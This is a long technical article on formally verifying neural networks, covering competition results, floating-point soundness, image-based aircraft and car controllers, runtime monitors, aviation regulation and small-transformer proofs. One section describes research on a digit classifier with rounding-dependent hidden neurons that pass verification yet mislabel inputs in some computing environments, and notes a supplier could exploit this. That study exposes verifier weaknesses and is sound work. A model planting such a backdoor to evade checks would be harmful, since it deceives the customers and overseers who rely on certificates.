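Random tests are a poor substitute for proof, however many are run. Suppose the lead of "cat" over "dog" is a weighted sum of the image's 3,072 values, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every value by 2/255 in the most damaging direction lowers the lead by 3,072 × 0.1 × 2/255, or about 2.4. Moving each value by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the lead by only about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel. A tester who adds random noise will therefore almost never come near the worst case. Programs that search for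 the damaging direction do much better, but a damaging image may still exist even if they fail to find one.

A certificate doesn't establish that the label is right. A network that called every picture a cat would be locally robust everywhere.

### Why the certified share is a test result

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and a verifier certifies. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with certification in mind. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition and had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a harder collection with 200 categories.

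| Images and distance | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The 66.0% is a statistic, even though each certificate behind it is a proof. A new picture will almost certainly lie outside all the small regions the verifier examined, so no existing certificate covers it. If new pictures come from the same source as the test images, the share that could be certified should be between about 65% and 67%, allowing for sampling error. If they come from another camera or show different weather, the share could be much lower. Littlewood and Strigini's requirement that test cases be a fair sample of what the system will meet therefore applies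 here too.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. The wide network is right more often than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. The verifier left 14.3% of the wide network's images undecided, so a perfect verifier might certify anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% of them all. The range for the standard network is 66.0% to 72.6%, so the wide network could have the higher certified accuracy under a perfect verifier. Training for greater distances also lowers ordinary accuracy, which fell from 83.5% to 57.2% when the standard design was trained for eight levels instead of two.

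A system could instead run the verifier on each picture as it arrives. A certificate would then guarantee that no alteration of at most ε had changed the label. But verifying some pictures would take more than 15 minutes, and the system would need a safe response for the many that fail verification.

### Pixel distance and what people see

Even a valid certificate covers few of the changes that people ignore. If a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, a value at the edge between a black object and a white wall can change by all 255 levels. People see the same picture, but the change is far larger than a certificate allows if it limits each pixel to a change of two levels, or even eight. A passing shadow or a slight turn of the camera has a similar effect. The specification is precise, but its fidelity is low because "every pixel stays within two levels" poorly captures "it is still the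 same object".

Two problem sets in the competition use more natural changes, and one of them concerns handwritten digits that lean to one side. A second network generates the leaning digits, and the certificate covers every digit it can generate within a given range. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 cases and found counterexamples for the other 8. The proofs apply to real leaning digits only if the generated ones resemble them, which somebody has to check by looking.

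The other set, MetaRoom, models a camera moving through a room. The verifier receives each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 cases, but the camera moves only about 0.01 millimeters or turns about 0.00025 degrees. A robot traveling at one meter per second covers 0.01 millimeters in ten millionths of a second. Even so, the tools found counterexamples in six cases. Some of these may be images no camera could produce, since the specification lets each pixel vary independently.

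High accuracy on ordinary test images does not indicate robustness. The competition also included three networks for recognizing traffic signs, whose accuracy on German signs ranged from 82% to 96%. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any of the other nine.

### How large a network the tools can handle

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition, or 94%. Solving a case means finding a proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit. The total is flattering because almost a third of the cases concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Its results on images varied more:

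| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 |
| Kaulen's certifiable networks | Not stated | 6 minutes on average | 60 | 38 |

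These shares are not comparable with certified accuracy. The people who proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer cases had removed those that a simple method could prove. Kaulen deliberately included cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

VGG-16, the largest network, is an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. Its cases allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 values, and a verifier's work grows with the number of values that can change. α,β-CROWN solved fifteen of the cases in less than half a minute each and took about 18 minutes for each of the other three. The tools can therefore do less with a network of this size than the parameter count suggests.

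Transformers, a newer design also used in language models, are much harder to verify. The proposers made the competition's transformers "relatively shallow and narrow", with two or three layers, and these networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The smallest model in the paper that introduced vision transformers has 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as these networks. Large language models have hundreds of billions or more. The competition also includes a version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, but its proposers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and gave it images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

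Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. A verifier normally has to fit the network's weights and the coefficients of its straight-line bounds on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to spread the memory load over two processors.

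Vorobyov and Ilyushin's first technique splits both the weights and the coefficients across processors. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, it cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, good bounds would have required the processors to exchange data at every step, so the technique used plain ranges in the split parts instead. The bounds remained valid but became looser. In a six-layer network they were off by almost 800, which is probably too much to be useful.

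The other technique splits only the weights. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single processor, but it reduced peak memory by only 34 to 39%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 networks. They found that in difficult proofs, most of the memory goes to settings that the verifier adjusts for each neuron, and splitting the weights does not reduce that memory. Extra processors also help little with the exponential number of ReLU cases.

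### Proofs that nobody can confirm

The competition's organizers can catch a false proof only if they know the right answer or another tool finds a counterexample. Most of the wrong answers they counted in 2026 were not false proofs. Agate, the tool with 955 wrong answers, had a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 wrong answers, including eight in the set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

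A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, in about one second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks, and Ladner and colleagues do not comment on the result. A bug seems more likely than a real advance, because ACT came tenth overall, solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 cases and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. However, the proposers had removed every transformer case for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

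SobolBox, another entrant, samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. This doesn't prove the property, and the tool's developer openly describes these answers as unsound. The organizers credited it with 204 proofs and counted only two wrong answers. A reader couldn't tell such a tool from a slow but sound verifier by the scores alone.

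Developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. It solved 3,108 cases with no wrong answers. That is a strong record, but it comes from testing the verifier on a few thousand problems, many of which have no known answer.

### Why the deployed network differs from the verified one

Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but the organizers check a counterexample by running the network in floating-point arithmetic. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could receive credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. In 2026 they ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software and checked the result exactly. A counterexample that missed the output condition by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but it could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner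 and colleagues acknowledge that even this run only approximates the exact network.

Floating-point arithmetic can give different results from exact arithmetic because it rounds. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even numbers. Under the default rounding rule, adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216. Double precision keeps 53 digits.

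```
                      2^24 + 1      then subtract 2^24
single precision:    16,777,216             0
double precision:    16,777,217             1
```

In single precision, the 1 is lost to rounding when the machine adds it to 2^24. If the machine computes 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 instead, it gets 1 in both formats, so the order of operations also affects the result. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides this work among many circuits. The order of these additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and it can vary from one run to the next.

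Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if everything it proves is true of every output the deployed network can produce, given its number format, its rounding and every order of operations that might occur. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't make it practically sound, because it would still analyze a different network from the one in use.

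Many verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by computing a lower and an upper limit for every result and rounding them outward. This protects the exact answer but not necessarily the deployed one. Suppose that the verifier and the machine both use single precision, and the machine computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24:

```
verifier uses the machine's order:
    2^24 + 1 is between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, so the result is between 0 and 2

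verifier uses the order 2^24 - 2^24 + 1:
    2^24 - 2^24 is exactly 0, so the result is exactly 1
```

The machine outputs 0. The limits from the first calculation include this output and those from the second exclude it, although both include the exact answer, 1. Szász and colleagues prove that limits computed in this way are practically sound if the machine always adds the numbers in one order and the verifier uses the same order. They also prove that if the machine may use any order, a verifier that uses the wrong one can miss a possible output. Adding from largest to smallest is not always the worst order, and they suspect that no efficient method can find the worst order in general.

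### A digit classifier with a hidden switch

To show that rounding matters, Szász and colleagues took a published network that recognizes handwritten digits and added a few neurons whose output depends on how the machine rounds. They connected these neurons so that the network works normally in some computing environments and mislabels the same images in others. One version labeled 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another did the reverse.

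The behavior of other versions depended on the order of additions. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, a common software library, one of them was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one at a time.

The researchers then used eight verifiers, in ten configurations, to try to certify the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of them, because each network can mislabel the images in some environment. Every configuration failed on the network that responded to precision and on the hardest of the networks that responded to order. Three of the configurations used β-CROWN, one of the methods in α,β-CROWN.

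The result for the hardest network is weaker evidence, since none of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered its hidden behavior. They argue that verifiers should still allow for it, because engineers can rarely list every order of operations a complex machine might use. The researchers also gave the verifiers no information about where the networks would run. An engineer with that information would probably have verified the network in the numerical format it would use, and so avoided the failure caused by precision.

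The experiment is most worrying for anyone who buys a network. A supplier who knows the customer's hardware could provide a network that passes verification and then misbehaves in use. The certificate would be correct about the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so checking it again would not help. Testing on the customer's machine would almost immediately expose the version that fails in single precision, but it might miss one that fails only under an unusual order of operations.

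The experiment does not show how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks, but a textbook limit suggests that the effect is usually small. When a machine adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10^−8 times the sum of their absolute values. For 3,072 numbers, that is about 0.02% of the sum. The limit is large compared with the answer only if numbers much larger than the answer cancel, as in 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, where the absolute values add up to more than 33 million and the answer is 1. Someone can design a network in which this happens, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce one.

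Reordering the operations can change an ordinary network's answer too, as shown in work by Shanmugavelu and others that Szász and colleagues cite. This presumably happens to images near the border between two labels. A verifier could allow for it by adding the textbook limit on rounding error to its bounds and certifying only images that clear the wider margin. The errors accumulate from layer to layer, so fewer images would be certified. The wider margin also wouldn't cover software that replaces the sums with a different algorithm, as some libraries do for image networks.

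### What it costs to close the gap

One reply is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested how well current tools can do this. They begin with SoftSign, which divides x by |x| + 1 and which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In single precision, x = 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994, because the machine rounds the divisor up. The difference is tiny, but it means that a proof in exact arithmetic that SoftSign never decreases does not hold for the program.

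One benchmark contains 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, each with a known correct answer. On average, eight general-purpose software verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them the source code of the mathematical functions that the programs call made little difference. Checking the program directly removes the gap between the exact network and the program, but current tools that do this lose nearly all of the scale that neural-network verifiers have achieved. This approach also does not cover the graphics processors on which most large networks run.

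Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem by storing every value as a whole number of small units, such as 256ths. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total never exceeds the largest number the machine can hold. Rounding then happens only at known places and by no more than a known amount, so Szász and colleagues consider this a possible route to practically sound verification. Whole numbers would also permit run-time checks like those of the Vital Coded Processor on the Paris metro. But engineers have to convert the network, which may reduce its accuracy. They also have to prove that no total overflows and verify the converted network instead of the original.

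Another option is to keep floating-point numbers and make the machine always perform operations in the same order. A verifier that follows that order and the same rounding rules would be practically sound. However, the machine can no longer schedule additions in whatever order is fastest. The verifier's developers also need details that hardware and library vendors may not publish, and a library update or a different batch size can mean the proof no longer applies. Szász and colleagues discuss fixed-point arithmetic and fixed ordering only briefly and give no figures for either, so it is hard to tell which would be less burdensome.

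Proofs that an independent program can check deal with errors in the verifier itself. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how the verifier Marabou produces them. For every case that it splits a problem into, Marabou has to show that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Suppose one case contains

```
x <= 1
y <= 2x
y >= 3
```

Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. Marabou records the multipliers, here 2 for the first inequality and 1 for each of the others. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but a checker only has to multiply, add and confirm the contradiction. If a rounding error has caused a false result in Marabou, the check fails for that case and the user gets a warning.

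The main drawback of these proofs is their size, since each contains a set of multipliers for every case. A method that always produced short proofs would show that NP equals coNP, an unproven claim in computer science that most theorists believe is false. Elboher and colleagues propose working with smaller networks to reduce proof size.

The checker must also be correct. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's checker is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. Its developers proved the checker correct, along with the theorem about linear inequalities it relies on. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an earlier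 account of the project, says the checker uses exact arithmetic. It also notes that greater reliability usually means handling smaller problems, so the checker offers several modes with different balances of reliability and problem size.

Checkable proofs would resolve the doubt about ACT's 200 transformer results, because the organizers could run the checker on each one. Such proofs would not have exposed the digit classifier that fails in single precision. That network works normally in exact arithmetic, so a verifier could produce a correct proof about it, and the checker would accept it.

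## Aircraft and cars steered from camera images

The collision-avoidance proofs described an aircraft's surroundings with a few numbers, such as an intruder's distance and speed. A proof about a controller that steers from camera images would need a description of every image the camera might produce, and nobody has one. The main research example is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the centerline. An ordinary program uses the two estimates to steer.

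Most of a safety theorem about this system is easy to write. The specification is that the aircraft never strays more than a fixed distance from the centerline, and textbook equations describe how it moves. The hard part is an environment assumption of the form "when the aircraft is three meters left of the centerline, the camera produces one of these images". The set of images would have to account for every skid mark, shadow and puddle. Bollig's remark about dogs also applies here, to the environment instead of the specification, because somebody would have to define exactly which arrays of pixels look like a taxiway.

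If the approximate set of images is too small, the camera will produce images outside it, and the proof won't apply to them. If the set is too large, it will include images that no camera could produce, and the proof may fail because of them. Local robustness certificates don't help much, since a shadow changes many pixels by far more than the certificates allow.

### An image generator in place of the camera

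Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates the images. (Sydney Katz led this work, while Guy Katz led Reluplex.) They trained this generator against a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator often classifies its images as real.

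The generator has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading error, and two "latent variables" that stand for everything else that can change the picture. The researchers connected its output to the controller's input:

```
real system:  position, heading, the rest of the world  ->  image  ->  steering
proof model:  position, heading, two latent variables   ->  image  ->  steering
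```

The combined network has only four inputs, so the cell-by-cell method that Julian and Kochenderfer used for collision avoidance can handle it. The researchers still had to simplify the problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how they reduced 200-by-360-pixel color images to 8-by-16 gray ones and replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitated it.

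The steering angle is −0.74 times the estimated distance in meters, minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 meters from the centerline and parallel to it, correct estimates turn the wheels 3.7 degrees back toward the line. If an image makes the network estimate 2 meters instead of 5, the wheels turn only 1.5 degrees. For each of 16,384 cells of position and heading, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles over all the images the generator could produce for that cell. A program then worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

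The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is within 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the center within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some starting points near the edge with the aircraft facing outward, where it probably has no time to turn.

All of this holds for images that the generator can draw. To check how well those represent the camera's images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each of their 10,000 training images to the closest image the generator could draw for the same position. In the worst match for the generator they chose, the runway edge was slightly tilted. Another generator they trained drew only the gaps between the centerline dashes. A proof using that generator would have been valid but would have left out much of the runway.

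Even when a generated image closely matches a real one, the proof covers only the generated image, and the slight difference might still change the steering. A local robustness proof around every generated image could solve this if it covered the largest measured distance, and the researchers suggest combining the two methods in future work. But the training images all came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-meter stretch of one runway, so the distances don't show how close the match would be in rain, at dusk or at another airport.

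After seeing their first verification results, the researchers excluded extreme latent values because they had noticed that these often produced images with odd flaws. Intel's engineers could turn the constraints they added into checkers, but a camera image doesn't come with latent values to check. The latent variables were meant to represent the aircraft's progress along the runway, which affects whether a dash is visible. Ladner and colleagues, whose competition still uses this network as a benchmark, describe the variables as accounting for "environmental changes", which suggests a much broader guarantee.

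### More faithful camera models

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting, so an engineer can read the environment assumption as a range of real conditions. The generator's taxiing images score 0.904 on a standard measure of similarity to the simulator's images, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.849 for the generator in the 2021 proof, which has about the same number of parameters.

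They also studied a simulated car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting conditions, with distances up to 60 meters and speeds up to 30 meters per second, into 10,000 cells. Using an earlier generator of gray images, they proved that the car stops in time from 6,536 cells and found failures in the other 3,464. Previous work had left 38% of the cells undecided. Most of the failures are probably unavoidable, because the car decelerates at 7.9 meters per second squared under full braking, and about 31% of the starting conditions leave too little room for any controller to stop.

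The result with the gray generator is complete, but that generator scores only 0.449 for similarity. With their own color generator, which scores 0.823, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which they had not yet analyzed. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either generator to a camera. They measured the similarity on simulated images, so the scores don't show how closely either generator matches a real camera.

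For some objects, a camera model can come from geometry instead of training. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use the known shape of a flat object, such as a stop sign or a runway marking, to calculate which pixels it covers from each camera position. They then train a network to estimate the camera's position, with a proven limit on its error. The limit holds only while the whole object is visible and the real black-and-white image differs from the calculated one by no more than a set number of pixels. These conditions are still assumptions about the world, but a tester can check them with a real sign and a real camera.

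### Error rates in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed images from the proof altogether. They ran Boeing's full-size TaxiNet on 11,108 test images and counted its mistakes. For heading, which they divided into three classes, the counts were:

| Actual heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
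|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft is heading straight, the network therefore outputs "left" with a probability of 2,139/7,035, or 30.4%. A similar table covers five positions across the taxiway. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with these probabilities, added simple rules for steering and movement, and used a tool called PRISM to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees.

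We can work out a short case by hand from their published model. The aircraft starts on the centerline, heading straight. Mistaken readings make it turn right with a probability of 26.6%. Once it is right of center and heading right, it has a 3.7% chance of mistakenly turning right again, which the model counts as exceeding 35 degrees. The probability of this failure within two steering decisions is therefore about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. That is high, partly because the model has only three headings, which makes two wrong turns look worse than they would be. PRISM does the same calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

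This method works for a network of any size because it doesn't require analyzing the network. The proof therefore covers only the steering rules and the aircraft's movement, and everything about perception comes from testing. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that this requires assuming that the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will see and that the mix of images never changes.

The mix of correct and incorrect readings changes with the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate counts for bright and dark conditions. With the aircraft centered and heading straight, TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's state correctly 964 times in bright conditions and reported one particular wrong heading 44 times. In the dark, it was correct 499 times and made that same mistake 621 times. A failure probability calculated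 from the bright images would not be valid in the dark.

The model also treats each image as an independent draw from the table. But a shadow that causes one wrong reading will probably still be there a moment later, so consecutive wrong turns are more likely than the model predicts. The generator method avoids this problem because it accounts for the worst image at every step, including the same bad image repeatedly, but it doesn't give the probability of the worst case.

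Rare errors are also hard to rule out. The network never read "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be up to about one in 700. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the tests. The tool could also handle only four steps.

### Proofs about weather that nobody drove in

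Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied small networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. On each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. Their simulator can show exactly the same view in different conditions, so for each of many points along the road they took a clear image and a degraded one and blended them:

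image(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), with s from 0 to 1

The proof covers every blend at every point, and the strength s may vary from point to point. A verifier calculates how far any blend can move the network's steering from its steering on the clear image.

The limit on steering comes from the width of the lane. The car has 0.668 meters to spare on each side. At 20 miles per hour, a constant steering error of 0.84 degrees would use this up in 1.85 seconds. The researchers certify a network if its average steering change over the whole lap cannot exceed 0.84 degrees, whatever the strength at each point. They then compared the certificates with three simulated laps in each full-strength condition:

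| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Certified, stayed in lane | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |
| Arterial, clear only | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane |
| Arterial, all conditions | Not certified, stayed in lane | Not certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |

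No certified network left its lane, although the one certified for low sun on the arterial used all 0.668 meters. The highway results are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers chose the 1.85 seconds to fit them. The arterial is a fairer test because they kept the same value there.

Full fog changed the clear-trained network's steering on the arterial by an average of 0.69 times the limit, but a blend with 41% fog changed it by 1.01 times the limit. A check at full strength alone would have missed this. Ghalan and colleagues say the partial-fog result explains why the car left its lane, but the car drove in full fog, where their criterion predicted success. They had not yet driven it at intermediate strengths.

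The criterion probably fails here because it averages the steering error over the whole lap. The arterial lap has 133 points, about 1.6 seconds apart. An error of ten times the limit at two neighboring points would very likely take the car out of its lane, but it would add only about 0.15 times the limit (20/133) to the average. A certificate therefore proves something about an average that happened to match most of the simulated drives, not that the car stays in its lane.

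The paper also overstates how much testing the proof replaces. It says that ten strengths at each of 133 points would make 10^133 combinations, too many to drive or sample. But the steering at one point doesn't depend on the strength at another, so the worst average is the average of the worst values at each point. Running the network on 1,330 images would therefore find the worst of all 10^133 combinations. What the proof adds is coverage of the strengths between those ten.

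Blended images also differ from real intermediate weather. A distant truck hidden by thick fog may still be hidden in somewhat thinner fog, but a half-strength blend of the clear and foggy images shows it at half its normal contrast. The researchers know such differences matter, because they abandoned a mathematical fog model that looked realistic but affected the steering far more than the simulator's fog did. They don't report comparing their blends with fog of intermediate density.

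Driving tests are still needed to show that the network steers well in clear conditions, since the certificate measures only how much the network's steering changes from its clear-weather steering. The proof doesn't cover other traffic, real cameras, or rain, which the simulator renders with random variation. The researchers propose the method as a complement to simulation.

### Declared conditions and the monitors that check them

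Engineers often limit a system's use to an operational design domain, the set of conditions its developer declares it fit for. For a taxiing system, this might be dry pavement in daylight at less than 10 meters per second. The domain is an environment assumption written in ordinary language, but a proof about images requires an assumption written in terms of pixels or latent variables, and somebody has to show that the two match. "Dry pavement in daylight" is far broader than the 200 meters of simulated runway used for the 2021 proof.

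Small differences in the domain can matter. Ghalan and colleagues treat their two roads as separate domains, because the international standard ISO 34503 lists road type and geometry among a domain's attributes. Fog was much harder to certify on the arterial, which has tighter corners. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) is part of the research on how to set a domain's limits.

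A monitor is a program that checks during operation whether the system is still inside its domain. It can easily check conditions that other instruments measure, such as speed, location and time of day. It is much harder to detect that an image is unlike those in the proof or the tests. As *Science of Safe AI* notes, a monitor has no ground truth to compare with while the system is running. For example, calculating the distance that Katz and colleagues measured requires the aircraft's true position, which the camera is used to find.

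Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a monitor that checks neuron activity inside the network. Using 5,554 separate images, they searched for activity patterns that occurred only when TaxiNet was wrong by more than 1 meter or 5 degrees. During operation, the monitor rejects any image that produces such a pattern, and the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system stops or switches to a safe mode.

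The monitor rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images. According to the published counts, they were 1,143 of the 3,333 images with the wrong heading class, about a third, and 840 images with the correct one. In the two-decision example above, this lowers the chance of turning too far from about 1% to 0.4%. That is a useful reduction, but 24% of the accepted images still have the wrong heading class.

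The researchers' model puts the chance of ten rejections in a row at only about 3 in 100 million because it assumes that each new image passes or fails independently. If low sun spoils one image, it will probably spoil the next nine. The system would then stop much more often than the model predicts. Stopping is mostly an inconvenience for an aircraft on a taxiway, but a system that lands aircraft would need a safe response other than stopping.

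A good monitor reduces the environment term in the union bound, because harm then requires both an unsuitable image and a failure to detect it. But the monitor's error rate comes from tests, so a proof that depends on the monitor needs test images from inside and outside the domain, including kinds of image not used to build it.

### What aviation authorities accept

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, which is guidance rather than law. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the current second issue to March 6, 2024, and lists a third as planned. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA asks developers to quantify how well the network's performance carries over to new data, verify the network against its requirements, and show that it behaves stably across the whole operational design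 domain, including unusual cases.

Proof could supply some of the evidence for stability, since the concept paper doesn't require particular tools. Proof can't easily replace the evidence about new data, which depends on whether the data are representative. The concept paper appears to contain nothing like DO-333's conditions for replacing tests with proofs.

EASA studied formal methods more directly in ForMuLA, a 2023 report with the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Its main example is a network that uses sensor readings to estimate how much longer a bearing will last. Sensor readings are easier to work with than camera images because engineers can state sensible limits for each reading. The report explores how proof could support certification but doesn't change any rules. In a separate two-year project for EASA, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification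 company Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet the agency's objectives for machine learning.

EASA is still developing binding rules for AI in aviation. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) says EASA published its first proposal on November 10, 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the public had three months to comment and that this was only the first step. EASA plans to follow the general framework with requirements for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving toward those requirements.

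The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also unfinished. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, has worked on it since 2019. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), listed a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

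*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to recognize the standard as a way to comply with the new rules. It describes a two-stage process of designing and validating the network, then implementing it and verifying it on the target hardware. The second stage matters because rounding on the real computer can invalidate a proof. Until the standard and EASA's rules are final, a developer who wants to replace a test of a learned component with a proof will probably have to persuade the authorities case by case, as Airbus did before DO-333.

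## Language models and agents

Like a proof about camera images, a proof about a language model needs a description of the possible inputs, which here means everything people might type, and a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable. Nobody has written either. A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so some of what it writes causes actions such as sending an email or paying a refund.

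Researchers have published guarantees for language models and agents. Some are theorems about a network's weights. Others are confidence intervals calculated from sampled answers, which makes them a form of testing. Still others are theorems about the ordinary software between a model and its tools, and so far only these could reasonably replace a test.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. On average, the transformers answered 99.92% of them correctly.

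Trying every input already proves that figure, but it takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and would be infeasible for a larger network. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the networks work. The main mechanism is attention, which takes a weighted average of the inputs. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one smaller. If the two largest inputs are 25 and 30, the 30 gets about 480 times the weight of the 25, and the network copies the 30 to the output.

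Averaging allows a shortcut. Suppose the input is 7, 12, 40, 25. The proof looks at inputs that keep the 40 and the final 25 but use only one other number, such as 7, 7, 40, 25 and 12, 12, 40, 25. If the network answers 40 for all of these, it must also answer 40 for the original, because a mixture of 7 and 12 can't do more damage than the worse of the two does alone. Checking only inputs with at most three different numbers takes about four million times fewer operations, but it confirms only 95.3% of the answers. Shorter proofs confirm even less:

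| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts of the network separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one of the tricks for adding up the parts | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Replace more of the parts with simple approximations | 2^21 | 28.3% |

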